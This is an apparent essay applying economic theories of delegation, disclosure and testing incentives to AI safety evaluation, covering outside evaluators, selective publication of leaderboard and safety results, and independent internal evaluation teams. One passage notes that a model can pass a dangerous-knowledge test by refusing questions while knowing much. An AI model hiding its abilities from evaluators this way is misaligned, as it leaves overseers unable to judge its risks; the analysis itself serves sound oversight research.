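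An AI developer could follow this order by writing its case for release and then paying an outsider to look for what is wrong with it. This works only if the outsider has enough time to search properly. The default also matters. Beniers and colleagues describe earlier work by Rotemberg and Saloner on a firm that would rather expand its existing production than add a product. The sales department first has to find evidence for the new product. The production department looks for arguments against it only if the sales department succeeds, so the firm doesn't pay to attack a proposal with no evidence behind it. If an AI model stayed unreleased by default, the developer would likewise have to make its case first. If the default is release, the people looking for danger have to make theirs, and if they find nothing, the model is released just as it would be if there were evidence that it was safe.

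### When the person who plans also does the work

Courts keep opposing searches apart, but many organisations have to decide whether the person who investigates a project should also carry it out. Lewis and Sappington (1997), in *Information management in incentive problems*, study an agent who gathers planning information and then decides how hard to work at reducing costs, which nobody else can observe. If one agent does both jobs, the best contracts are extreme, either giving the agent exceptionally strong incentives to keep costs down or making the principal share much of the cost. If the principal can give planning and production to different agents, these distortions disappear and she gets the outcome she most wants, except that she loses any economies of scope, the savings from having one party do both jobs.

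If a builder estimates the cost of a house and then builds it for a price based on the estimate, he profits from a high estimate. Using a surveyor who won't do the building removes that incentive. An AI developer could have the same incentive when it assesses how difficult a safeguard would be and then has to install it. But the exception for economies of scope may be large in AI, because an outside evaluator starts out knowing less about a model than the people who trained it.

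Khalil, Kim and Shin (2006) reach a more mixed answer in *Optimal Task Design*. They study planning whose results only the planner can observe, so the principal can't pay directly for a good plan. Letting the planner also carry out the project may help, because a planner who bears the plan's consequences has a reason to investigate properly. But linking the two jobs more closely doesn't always make information more valuable to the planner, and partial integration encourages planning best. Threatening to give the project to a second agent can make the first easier to motivate. The principal may also change the size of the project to make information more valuable, and can end up investing more than would be ideal if she could observe everything.

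Applied loosely to AI, this result suggests letting developers evaluate their own models while a government or customer keeps the option of giving later work to someone else. A developer that evaluated its model carelessly would then risk losing that work. The threat would have to be realistic, though, and an outside group can take over only the testing, because the developer owns the model's weights and the computers.

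Both theories treat information as useful for the project, but in a third, early information has no social value. *Public-private partnerships versus traditional procurement* (Hoppe and Schmitz, 2012) returns to the choice Hart studied between hiring one firm to build and run a public facility and hiring a separate firm for each task. It adds the possibility that the government will later want changes, such as room for new equipment in a hospital. The builder can work on a flexible design that makes such changes cheaper. Nobody can observe this work directly, but the parties could prove an imperfect sign of it in court. A builder who succeeds can then pay to learn early what the changes will cost. Whoever runs the building would discover this later for free, so early knowledge only helps the firm bargain.

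In an invented example, a flexible design takes the builder 1 unit of effort and succeeds half the time. Later changes are worth 20 to the government and cost 16 with an ordinary design. With a flexible design they are equally likely to cost 2 or 10, and the builder can spend 1 to find out which.

With a single contract, a firm that knows the cost is 10 will refuse a lower price. The government can't tell which case it faces, so it always offers 10 and overpays by an average of 4 when the design succeeds, or 2 overall. After paying for the information, the firm expects to gain 1.5 from the overpayment. This is more than the effort costs, so the firm works on the design without a bonus.

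With separate contracts, the operator doesn't yet know the cost when it agrees to the changes, so it accepts the average of 6. The builder now needs a bonus to make working worthwhile. If the sign of effort is right 60 per cent of the time, the bonus has to be 5, because working raises the chance of getting it only from 40 to 60 per cent. That bonus costs the government 3 on average, so a single contract is cheaper. If the sign is right 90 per cent of the time, a bonus of 1.25 is enough and costs 1.125 on average, so separate contracts are cheaper.

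Hoppe and Schmitz find that separate contracts become more attractive as the sign of effort becomes more accurate and early information becomes more expensive. They are also more attractive if the information gathering is hidden from the government, or if the government cares about the firms' profits as well as its own budget, since it then minds the waste. If information is too expensive to gather, or the changes matter too little, the firm doesn't investigate early and the government doesn't mind which arrangement it uses.

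This theory favours leaving evaluation with the developer when proof of effort is poor, as it is for safety, but the result depends on early knowledge being useless to everyone except the firm. The purpose of a safety evaluation is to learn before release whether a model could help someone make a weapon, so the theory leaves out the main benefit of searching. It is more relevant to bargaining over safeguards, where a developer that privately knows a safeguard is cheap can tell a government that it is expensive and ask for something in return.

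There is little evidence on these theories from actual behaviour. *Public-Private Partnerships versus Traditional Procurement*, by Hoppe, Kusterer and Schmitz, reports an experiment in which giving one contractor both the building and the operating strengthened the incentive to make cost-reducing investments, whether they improved the service or damaged it. This supports Hart's prediction about combining the two jobs, but the experiment was about investment, so it is little guide to who would search harder for bad news.

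### Evaluators whom the developer can overrule

Most outside evaluators can't stop a release. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, explain why this could reduce how much evaluators find. Formal authority is the right to decide, and real authority is effective control over the decision. A boss with formal authority often approves what a subordinate proposes because she knows too little to choose better, which gives the subordinate real authority. If she learns enough to choose for herself, she can overrule him, and his research makes no difference.

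In their theory, the agent looks for a project to recommend, and the principal may investigate too. The principal learns the facts with probability *E* and the agent with probability *e*. The agent gains *b* if his favourite project goes ahead, and a fraction β of that on average if the principal's favourite does. He searches harder until the burden of raising *e* slightly further equals the benefit. Per unit of *e*, that benefit is (1 − E)b if the principal can overrule him and (1 − βE)b if the choice is his.

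If *b* is 1, β is 0.2 and the cost of searching is e²/2, these benefits are also the agent's chances of success. Suppose the principal has a fixed chance of 0.5 of learning the facts herself. The agent's chance is then 0.5 if she can overrule him and 0.9 if she can't. If her chance is 0.9 instead, his falls to 0.1 if she can overrule him and to 0.82 if she can't.

For AI, this suggests that an evaluator without a say over release will work least on subjects the developer already understands well, and harder on subjects where the developer would have to take its word, such as specialised biology. SecureBio couldn't have blocked the release of GPT-6.2 Astra, but it had some real authority of this kind, since OpenAI fixed the missing refusals after hearing about them.

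However, an AI developer that learns nothing can still release its model, an option the principal in the theory lacks. In the theory, a principal who learns nothing approves the agent's proposal, because choosing a project at random could turn out badly. Aghion and Tirole list urgency among the things that give subordinates more influence, because a busy boss has no time to check their proposals. In AI, an approaching launch date could instead reduce subordinates' influence, because nobody may have time to act on a worrying result.

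The theory's agent also cares only about which project goes ahead, whereas evaluators may value a finding because they can publish it, build a reputation on it or use it to warn a government. An evaluator with editorial control therefore has some reason to search even if the developer will ignore the report. It has much less reason if the developer also decides whether anyone else can read the report.

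Aghion and Tirole contrast their theory with theories of monitoring, in which everyone already knows what would count as wrongdoing, such as cheating on taxes or stealing from an employer. In those theories, more checking always improves behaviour. Checking whether a developer ran the tests it promised is close to monitoring. Looking for abilities that nobody has imagined depends more on the searcher's initiative, which close control can weaken.

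A veto over release would give an evaluator a stronger reason to search, but an evaluator with different priorities might block a model that does more good than harm. The developer would also have less reason to investigate. Aghion and Tirole show that when a principal (here, the developer) gives an agent (the evaluator) the right to decide, the agent's effort rises and the principal's falls. If the developer has much better access to the model, losing some of its effort could cancel the benefit of the evaluator's extra effort.

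A veto can even make the evaluator less diligent. Aghion and Tirole consider an agent who knows in advance of one option that he quite likes but the principal dislikes. For a cautious evaluator, that option could be blocking the release. If blocking is worth 0.6 to the evaluator in the example above, it can get most of what it wants without investigating. Its chance of learning the facts is then 0.4 with a veto and 0.5 without one. The remedy is to exclude the unwanted option in advance, or to limit when the agent can choose it. An evaluator's veto might therefore count only if it comes with specific evidence of danger.

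Other arrangements fall between advice and a veto. Under what Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation, the agent can go ahead without permission, and the principal can reverse the decision only with difficulty. She does so only when a great deal is at stake, so the agent keeps most of the incentive to search. For AI, an evaluator's objection could delay a release unless the developer's board publicly overruled it. Having to explain the decision to customers and officials would discourage the board from overruling.

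A developer could also promise to react strongly to what evaluators find. *Motivating Agents to Acquire Information* (2017) examines two advisers who care about a decision but receive no payment for their information. The decision-maker can't be sure how accurate it is, and their findings may conflict. Her best rule is to make the decision more sensitive to their joint findings than the information alone would justify, because advisers work harder when their findings have more influence. A developer could do this by agreeing beforehand to add safeguards if evaluators get certain results. OpenAI's thresholds have this form, though OpenAI also judges whether a model has crossed them. The promise would motivate outsiders more if the developer couldn't reinterpret the results after seeing them.

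Formal authority also affects whether people pass on what they already know. In Aghion and Tirole's theory, a subordinate may have a hint that would help his boss investigate. He benefits from sharing it only if β exceeds *e*, meaning that he gains more from her favourite project than he expects from getting his own way. With β at 0.2 and *e* at 0.5, he keeps quiet. An agent with the right to decide has less to fear from a well-informed boss, because she can't overrule him and may help him when his own search fails. In the theory, an independent agent therefore always shares at least as much as a subordinate, unless agent and boss want nearly the same thing and sharing itself has a downside.

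An engineer inside an AI company could be in the subordinate's position. He may have noticed strange behaviour during training and want a careful fix, but expect his managers to choose a quick one if he tells them. Levitt and Snyder (1997), in *Is no news bad news?*, identify another obstacle to early warnings. They study an agent who privately learns how likely his project is to succeed. The principal can get this information at no extra cost only if she won't use it to intervene and affect the outcome. Intervention weakens the link between the agent's earlier work and the result, which gives him less reason to do that work well.

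A safety warning is worth little if nobody acts on it, so a developer has to accept the drawbacks of intervening. It may have to reward engineers for reporting a problem as well as for producing a successful model. A separate evaluator can give the warning without admitting a fault of its own. But if the developer then cancels the project, the engineers' earlier work goes unrewarded, whoever gave the warning.

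### How a second evaluator can make things worse

Suppose one evaluator has a 0.6 chance of finding a particular fault. A second evaluator with the same chance, working independently, would raise the chance that at least one of them finds it to 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84. But if each relaxes because the other is also looking, and their individual chances fall to 0.3, the pair's chance is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.51, which is lower than the single evaluator's 0.6. The pair does worse than the single evaluator whenever each one's chance falls below about 0.37.

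A simple calculation shows how much less rational evaluators might search when there are two of them. The calculation assumes that both want the fault found but don't care who finds it, and that the cost of searching rises with the square of the chance of success. Extra work by one evaluator matters only when the other misses the fault. If an evaluator working alone would choose a chance *r* of finding it, each member of a pair chooses a chance of r/(1 + r).

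| Chance when working alone | Chance for each of two | Chance that the pair finds the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| 0.6 | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| 0.8 | 0.44 | 0.69 |

A second evaluator helps most when the first would have been careless working alone. If the first alone would have had more than about a 0.62 chance of finding the fault, adding a second reduces the overall chance of finding it. In the middle row, the pair barely improves on one evaluator. A fall in each evaluator's chance from 0.6 to 0.3 is larger than this calculation predicts, but it could happen if each wrongly believed that the other had a 0.5 chance of finding the fault.

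A developer and an outside evaluator can each search less because they expect the other to search. In Aghion and Tirole's theory, the principal investigates less when the agent is more likely to learn the facts. A developer that knows an outside group will test for biological misuse may move its own biologists to other work, while the outside group may assume the developer has already covered the obvious cases. The effort example in the previous section reached a combined total of 1.17 only because neither side reacted to the other.

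A second evaluator can also make the developer search harder, because the developer has a reason to find a fault first if an outsider's discovery would embarrass it. This seems more likely when the outsider can publish and tests after the developer has declared the model safe. The two are more likely to rely on each other when they share their results privately and neither will be held responsible for a missed fault.

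How evaluators receive credit also matters. Someone who gains from finding a fault, even if a colleague finds it too, has no reason to search less hard. If each evaluator wrote a report before seeing the other's results, it would be clearer who found what. Dividing the work by subject also makes responsibility clear, but it removes the second check on each subject, which was the reason for having two evaluators.

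Even if two evaluators both work hard, the second adds less when they tend to miss the same faults. Suppose that half of all faults are familiar and each evaluator finds them with probability 0.9, while the other half are unusual and each finds them with probability 0.3. Each evaluator then finds 0.6 of all faults on average. Together they find 0.99 of the familiar faults and 0.51 of the unusual ones, for an average of 0.75. They would average 0.84 if each had an independent 0.6 chance of finding every fault. If they run identical tests and get identical results, the second evaluator adds nothing.

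*The Choice of Political Advisors* (Park and Squintani, 2024) studies a related choice by a leader who can consult one adviser or two. One adviser largely agrees with the leader but has information that is less precise or overlaps with what the leader already knows. The other is more biased but has better or more independent information. An AI developer faces a similar choice between a friendly contractor that runs the developer's own tests and a critical outsider that designs new ones. The contractor may be easier to work with, but the outsider is more likely to find a fault that those tests missed.

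## Why a developer may prefer not to test

A developer may avoid looking for risks because it would have to act on what it finds, whereas an outside evaluator may search less if nobody will act on its findings. A bad result can delay a release and oblige the developer to add safeguards it had promised. If the law requires companies to disclose known risks, a developer that discovers one has to tell customers, who may then leave. If the model later hurts someone, the test report may help to prove in court that the company knew of the risk. A developer that never runs the test avoids these consequences.

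### The choice in numbers

Suppose releasing a model is worth 100 to its developer. The model is dangerous with probability 0.1, and a dangerous model causes harm of 1,000. The developer bears a share *L* of that harm, for example through lawsuits and lost customers, and other people bear the rest. A perfect test costs 2, and a bad result stops the release.

Without a test, the developer gains 100 and expects to pay 0.1 × 1,000 × *L*, where *L* is the share of the harm it bears, which leaves 100 − 100*L*. With a test, it releases the model nine times in ten and never causes harm, so it expects 0.9 × 100 − 2 = 88. It therefore tests only if *L* exceeds 0.12. For society, which counts all the harm, testing is still worth 88, but releasing the model untested is worth 100 − 100 = 0. A developer that bears 8 per cent of the harm expects 92 if it doesn't test, so it skips a test that would make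 society 88 better off.

Subsidies for testing would change few decisions. Even if the test were free, the threshold would fall only from 0.12 to 0.10, because the developer would still lose a release worth 100 one time in ten.

Letting the developer ignore a bad result would not give it a reason to test either. At 8 per cent, it earns 100 − 80 = 20 even from a release it knows to be dangerous, so it would release whatever the test showed and the 2 spent on testing would be wasted. If it must act on a bad result, testing leaves it 4 worse off instead of 2. A strict commitment to act on bad results therefore makes the developer less willing to test, even though it makes the test more useful to the public.

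Harsher penalties for developers that knew about a danger can also discourage testing. Suppose a court would make the developer pay for half the harm if it knew the model was dangerous, and for 8 per cent if it didn't. Releasing a model it knew was dangerous would lose the developer 400, so it would stop the release after a bad test result. Testing would be worth 88 to the developer and not testing would be worth 92, so it wouldn't test and would never face the harsher penalty.

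The developer has more reason to test if it can fix what it finds. If it could remove the danger for 30 and then release the model, testing would be worth 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 70 − 2 = 95. It would then test whenever it bore more than 5 per cent of the harm. OpenAI could fix GPT-6.2 Astra's missing refusals within days, so learning about them barely disrupted its plans. A developer has much less reason to look for a fault that might force it to abandon a model.

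### Why customers should suspect a silent seller

Hiding a bad result may not work if customers know that the developer ran the test. Grossman (1981) explains why in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, with the example of a seller whose boxes each hold up to 100 apples. The buyer can't see inside a box but knows that the seller has counted the apples. The seller can be vague about the number but can't lie, because the buyer can count the apples later and prove the label wrong.

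A seller with a full box of 100 apples will say so. Buyers then know that a silent seller has at most 99, so a seller with 99 also does better by giving the number. The same reasoning applies to each lower number, so buyers assume that an unlabelled box is empty. Grossman shows that this holds even for a single seller who will never meet the buyer again.

The same reasoning applies to AI if everyone knows that a developer has tested whether its model can help someone make a biological weapon. A developer with a reassuring result would want to publish it, so if the developer publishes nothing, customers should assume the worst.

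Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same conclusion about a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product. Buyers presume that anything he withholds is unfavourable, so he discloses everything. Milgrom points out, however, that the buyers in his model can verify even the claim "I have reported everything I know". AI customers can't verify that claim, because a developer may run hundreds of tests during training and outsiders rarely know how many there were or what they covered.

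In a second version of Milgrom's theory, the buyer can absorb only some of the data, and the salesman reports the most favourable part. A buyer who has time to study ten results out of two hundred should therefore expect to see the best ten. A sensible buyer will allow for this, but will still learn less than from the full set.

Customers also have to know that a danger is possible before they can be suspicious of silence about it. Li, Peitz and Zhao (2014), in *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness*, find that a monopolist is less likely to disclose a product's bad effects when more of its customers are unaware that it could have any. Grossman's argument is weaker still when the harm falls on people who aren't customers, since their suspicion doesn't lower the price.

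### Hiding among developers that never tested

Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, consider customers who can't tell whether a company that discloses no test results has tested its product. Some of these companies are hiding bad results, and others never ran tests. The untested products are of average risk, so customers judge the group as a whole to be less risky than the products with the worst results.

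A simplified example shows how much a developer can hide in this way. Suppose a model's risks cost the customer between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely, and customers reduce the price they will pay by the cost they expect. Developers that have tested their models can publish the results or withhold them.

| Share of developers that tested | Risk customers expect from a silent developer | Share of tested developers that stay silent |
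|---|---|---|
| 50% | 59 | 41% |
| 90% | 76 | 24% |
| 99% | 91 | 9% |
| 100% | 100 | None |

If half of the developers have tested, customers should expect a risk of 59 from one that stays silent, so any developer that has found a higher risk does better by keeping quiet. Grossman's result holds only in the last row, where customers know that every developer has tested. If just one developer in a hundred has not tested, the riskiest 9 per cent of those that have can still hide their results by staying silent.

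Now suppose that the law makes developers publish the results of any test they run. Customers can then conclude that a developer with no published results hasn't tested, and they expect its model to have the average risk of 50. A developer that tests must publish the result whether it is good or bad, and its risk will also be 50 on average. Testing therefore gains it nothing on average, so no developer will pay for a test. When disclosure is voluntary and half of the developers test, a developer can publish a good result to raise its price and keep a bad one secret. A test is then worth about 17 to a developer on average, so those that can test for less will do so.

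In Polinsky and Shavell's own model, a test still has some value to the company under compulsory disclosure, because a company that knows its product's risk can also set a better price. If demand is linear, that value is half the test's value to society. But they prove that the test is always worth less to the company than under voluntary disclosure, because a company that tests can no longer hide a bad result and one that doesn't test faces less suspicion.

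Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either compulsory or voluntary disclosure of test results could be better for society. Compulsory disclosure reveals the bad results of the tests that companies run, while voluntary disclosure leads to more tests, which reveal more good results. For AI, this advantage of voluntary disclosure looks small, because the main purpose of a safety evaluation is to find the dangerous models. However, Polinsky and Shavell assume that a company can't make its product safer after testing it, whereas an AI developer that is free to keep a bad result secret might at least fix the fault.

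An earlier paper, *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1985), found that compulsory disclosure can discourage testing. In its model, sellers test and disclose the results when disclosure is voluntary, but may choose not to test when it is compulsory. Because the paper assumes that testing is free, a seller who stays silent under voluntary disclosure has no good excuse. If the law requires disclosure, the seller can explain its silence by saying that it never tested the product.

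Economists disagree about whether it matters that compulsory disclosure reduces testing. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, argues that voluntary disclosure leads sellers to spend too much on information, some of which only helps them get a better price. In his model, compulsory disclosure is the better rule for sellers, and the fall in testing is an improvement.

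*Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* (Bar-Gill and Porat, 2017) shows that Shavell's result depends on sellers and buyers starting with the same information. In one example, a woman who has lived in a house for ten years suspects that there is water under the foundations. A surveyor could find out, and the damage could then be limited. But if she has to disclose the report, she may prefer not to hire a surveyor, so that buyers assume her house has ordinary risks. Owners of sound houses may pay for unnecessary surveys to distinguish themselves from owners like her.

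AI developers often resemble this homeowner, because they already know more about a model than outsiders do. If compulsory disclosure discourages tests, it may therefore discourage them most at the companies that already suspect a problem. Voluntary disclosure is no better in Bar-Gill and Porat's basic model, because sellers hide bad news and buyers don't know what to repair. Bar-Gill and Porat also consider requiring disclosure only after the sale, which gives sellers more reason to investigate than requiring it beforehand and still lets buyers make repairs. For AI, such a rule might work for faults that customers can guard against, but the disclosure would come too late for anyone harmed on the day of release.

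### What AI developers publish

Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks AI models, offers unusually good evidence that some developers publish results selectively. Visitors enter a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score for each model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 organisations between January 2024 and April 2025. It found that some developers tested several private versions of a model and published only the score of the one they preferred. Meta had 27 private versions on the main site shortly before releasing its Llama 4 models, and Google had 10 in the first three months of 2025.

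Singh and colleagues also tried the method themselves, first by submitting two identical copies of a small model under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. A developer that published only the higher score in each pair would have gained several places.

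LMArena, which operates the site, disputed the findings in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It says that any developer may submit as many private versions as the site has room for, and that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlap, so the difference is ordinary statistical noise. This is a fair objection to treating 17 points as a measure of the advantage, but a developer that picks its best score benefits from this kind of noise. If each score has a 95 per cent margin of error of about 21 points, the better of two identical copies will score about 6 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 21 points too high.

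The gain would be larger if the versions really differed, but its size is uncertain. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Most of them work for Cohere, a developer that competes on the same leaderboard. The leaderboard measures how much people like a model's answers, so the study shows how developers treat favourable scores, but not that they hide dangers.

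In September 2025, LMArena (2025) limited its leaderboard to generally available models and began to publicly log changes to its methods. The company now calls itself Arena, and its April 2026 policy requires a developer to confirm in writing that the version it tests before release is identical to the one it intends to release (Arena, 2026). Arena removes the model from the leaderboard if it isn't public within two weeks of the score. These rules make it harder for a developer to release a different model from the one it tested. They do not by themselves stop a developer from testing many versions and releasing the one with the luckiest score. Singh and colleagues had recommended publishing every score permanently and limiting how many versions a developer can test at once, for example to three.

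Developers have also been selective about which kinds of safety test they report. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) compared reports on seven AI systems, most of them released in 2024. It looked for tests of what a model could do before the developer added safeguards, and of whether it still helped with dangerous requests afterwards. OpenAI reported both for its o1 model. Anthropic reported only the tests before safeguards for Claude 3.5, and Google reported only the tests after safeguards for Gemini 1.5. Meta said it had tested Llama 3.1 but gave almost no detail, and DeepSeek reported no safety evaluation of R1.

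Bowen and colleagues then showed why both kinds matter. They tested four models' knowledge of potentially dangerous chemistry with questions harmless enough to avoid the safeguards, and also rewrote the questions as requests from someone trying to make a chemical weapon. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both answered 70 to 75 per cent of the knowledge questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15 per cent. A report on knowledge alone would have made the two models look equally risky. The comparison was a demonstration rather than a full safety evaluation, and the models are now old. Testing has since become more thorough in at least one case, as SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra both with and without some of its safeguards.

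The gaps in these reports may have explanations other than developers hiding bad results. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) lists other reasons for keeping safety research private. Publication can help rivals or people who want to defeat the safeguards, and some staff don't want to write a paper. These good reasons for secrecy also make it easier to hide bad results, because outsiders can't tell which reason applies.

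Delaney and colleagues counted 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 31 were about better use of human feedback, which also makes products more helpful. Nine were about safety evaluations, and only one was about deliberately building small examples of deceptive or otherwise worrying models to study them. This pattern fits with companies preferring research that improves their products, but the count excludes unpublished work and anything after July 2024.

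Developers have also published damaging findings, which a simple theory that sellers reveal only good news can't explain. OpenAI announced that GPT-6.2 Astra met the company's own "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, a result that a developer trying to hide risk would keep quiet. Anthropic has described how a model can do well on common safety measures and still help a scammer.

Developers may have several reasons to publish evidence that a model is dangerous. Delaney and colleagues think a good reputation for safety helps a company attract staff and customers. A developer may also expect an outside evaluator or an employee to reveal the problem if it doesn't. And a dangerous ability is often a valuable one, so announcing that a model is extremely good at hacking partly serves as advertising. Publishing its finding about GPT-6.2 Astra did not stop OpenAI from releasing the model. A company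 would give better evidence of candour if it published a finding with no such benefit and then lost money by acting on it. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra comes closer to that.

### Tests too weak to find the danger

A weak test can be more attractive to a developer than either a thorough test or no test, because it may produce a clean report that reassures people who can't judge the test's quality.

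Suppose a clean report adds 10 to the value of a release in the earlier example, and a weak test costs 1 and finds the danger half the time. A developer that bears 8 per cent of the harm expects a payoff of 92 without a test and 97 with the thorough one. With the weak test, it releases the model 95 times in 100 and expects 0.95 × 110 − 0.05 × 80 − 1 = 99.5, so it chooses the weak test, which leaves an expected harm of 50. It would choose the thorough test only if it bore more than 13 per cent of the harm.

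*Test Design*, a theoretical article, predicts that simple pass/fail tests will dominate markets in which sellers choose what information to provide. A planner could make buyers better informed by setting a higher standard for a pass. An AI model can also pass a safety test because the testers did too little to draw out its abilities. For example, a model that refuses every question about nerve gas will get a low score for dangerous knowledge even if it knows a great deal.

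Testing can be weak even when nobody intends to deceive. A team may recheck an alarming result in case it is a mistake but accept a reassuring one without checking. If a test wrongly clears a dangerous model one time in five and its errors are independent, a team that stops at the first clean result has a 49 per cent chance of clearing the model within three attempts. The team might run every test honestly but report only the last one.

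### How to make ignorance less attractive

The most direct remedy is a duty to test as well as to disclose. Polinsky and Shavell note that compulsory disclosure would not reduce testing if a government could perfectly control how much companies test, but they give examples of how far real rules fall short. American manufacturers have to check that a bicycle's brakes work for a rider of 150 pounds, but not for a heavier one, and don't have to check how long the brake cables last. Mattress makers have to test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether the smoke is poisonous. A law that requires specific AI tests would have similar gaps, and a developer could satisfy it with a weak search for risks, though it could no longer use the excuse that no test took place.

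Registering tests in advance deals with selective publication. Before testing, a developer would tell an outside body which version it would test, how, and when it would report. Medical researchers register drug trials this way, partly because companies that pay for trials have an interest in the results. If a registered AI test then produced no report, everyone would know that a result was missing, and Grossman's argument would apply again. But a developer could still run tests in private first and register only those it expected to pass. A register would therefore work better if somebody could compare it with the developer's own computer records.

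Courts can also hold a developer responsible for what it should have known. Suppose the developer in the earlier example had to pay for half the harm if it skipped a test that a careful company would have run. Not testing would then be worth 50 instead of 92, and the developer would choose the test worth 88. The court would have to decide which tests a careful company runs, which is difficult while the field has few settled standards.

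The general liability rule also matters. Under negligence, a company pays only if it took too little care. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, companies take just enough care to avoid paying, so customers still bear the harm and compulsory disclosure can still discourage testing. But care in their model means care in making the product, and the result could change if courts also counted testing as care. Under strict liability, a company pays for harm however careful it was. Customers will be compensated, so they don't need to know the risk, and compulsory disclosure makes no difference. In the testing example, strict liability would raise *L* to 1 if the developer could pay and victims could prove what had harmed them, but after a catastrophe neither might be possible.

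Heavier penalties for hiding results are less reliable. *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules* (Dahm, González and Porteiro, 2017) finds that stricter enforcement reduces selective reporting but also reduces the search for information, so the best policy may allow some concealment. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017) finds that a seller may disclose less often when damages or the chance of getting caught rise, possibly because buyers who expect compensation worry less about a seller's silence. However, *No news is good news* (Marinovic and Varas, 2016), which models companies whose value changes over time, finds that a stricter legal environment can be an efficient way to get information to investors, even though the threat of lawsuits discourages announcements of good news.

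Finally, other people can start tests that a developer would rather avoid. Bowen and colleagues didn't need an invitation to test their four models, because they used versions that were already available. Rivals have a reason to do the same. *Testing by Competitors in Enforcement of Product Standards* (Plambeck and Taylor, 2015) studies companies that test each other's products in the hope of getting them banned from sale. It finds that testing by a regulator reduces testing by competitors and can weaken companies' efforts to meet the standard. It also finds that relying on competitors to find violations, with the regulator only checking their evidence, works well in industries with a moderate number of strong brands selling high-quality products.

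The market for advanced AI models roughly fits that description, and the Chatbot Arena study shows what a competitor's staff can discover when their product is at a disadvantage. But rivals can usually test a model only after its release, with its safeguards switched on. They also have no reason to publicise a danger that their own models share.

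## Separate evaluation teams inside the developer

A developer can reduce its incentive to avoid testing by assigning evaluation to employees who neither build nor sell the model. This is the mildest kind of separation, because the evaluators and the engineers still work for the same company. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) suggests an evaluation team that is independent of the people who build the models and reports directly to the organisation's leaders. It also argues that nothing can replace evaluation inside the developer, because the developer's researchers have deeper access to the model and know more about its design.

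Employees can also start testing earlier. Shevlane and colleagues want developers to test weaker models before a large training run, and the new model at regular intervals during it. If the results are worrying, engineers can change the training data or tasks, or train a smaller model instead. Acting on the same discovery a week before launch is much more expensive.

### What makes an internal team independent

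A separate evaluation team gains little independence if the executive in charge of launches still sets its goals. The reporting line determines who hears bad news first and who can stop it going further. Suppose a finding must pass through three managers to reach the board, and each passes it on in full 80% of the time. The board then receives the full finding only about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). If evaluators can speak to the board directly, no manager can soften the message, though some directors may not know enough about AI to ask good questions.

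Budgets matter because evaluators compete with engineers for computing power. An executive who would rather not know about a danger can leave the evaluators short of staff or time, without having to suppress a report. This is harder if the board fixes the evaluators' budget a year in advance.

Following the earlier idea, an evaluation team's objection could delay a release until somebody overrules it. The company might require a named executive to do so in writing, which would leave a record that a court might read later.

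Evaluators also need protection from the people their reports embarrass. Professional standards for internal auditors give the board a say in appointing, paying and removing the head of the department. The same rule would suit a head of AI evaluation, but the evaluation staff would still depend on ordinary managers for promotion.

### Cash instead of shares

AI companies pay their staff partly in shares, which may lose value if the company delays or cancels a model. *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues that nearly everyone responsible for raising the alarm could therefore lose a lot of money by doing so. It proposes paying them in cash instead.

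One commenter estimated that mid-level engineers and researchers at large AI companies earn $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in shares. At that rate, an evaluator earning $900,000 receives $1.8 million in shares over three years. A warning that delays a model and lowers the company's value by 5 per cent would cost her $90,000, and one that stops the model and lowers the value by 20 per cent would cost her $360,000, more than her annual cash salary.

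An evaluator who owns shares in the developer has a reason to prevent a disaster that would ruin the company. But the shares also lead her to weigh risks as the company does, so she too may be better off if nobody tests for harm to other people.

The main objection in the post's discussion is that a warning is more convincing if it costs the person giving it a lot of money. The reply was that a company should act on the estimated risk, not on how much an employee sacrificed to report it. The person who raised the objection agreed, but doubted that real companies would do so, and still favoured cash on balance. The objection also applies only to warnings that evaluators actually give. If shares make each warning more convincing but discourage most evaluators from giving one, the company may learn less overall.

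Another objection is the expense. Paying a thousand such employees in cash instead of shares would cost about $600 million a year, but few of them work on evaluation, and a team of 50 would cost $30 million. The company would also have to decide who counts as an evaluator, and staff would find it harder to move into and out of that role. One commenter wanted to remove profit-based shares from all technical and policy staff. Others suggested shares that pay out only if AI proves safe and hugely beneficial, or a large prize for warnings that prove correct. Someone replied that a prize would exclude competent people who need a regular income.

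Paying evaluators in cash instead of shares would make their reports more trustworthy, but executives who hold shares could still lose money by acting on those reports. Evaluators would also still face other pressures, such as a manager's power to withhold promotions.

### Who tests, who reviews and who decides

At OpenAI, staff test the models and the internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group can recommend anything from approving a release to requiring more tests or stronger safeguards. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject this advice, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision.

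That committee is a possible check on OpenAI's executives. Peters reports in *Openai independent safety board stop model releases* that it can delay launches, but that the company's leaders brief it on safety evaluations. If the committee hears mainly from the people it supervises, it may not know when to delay a launch.

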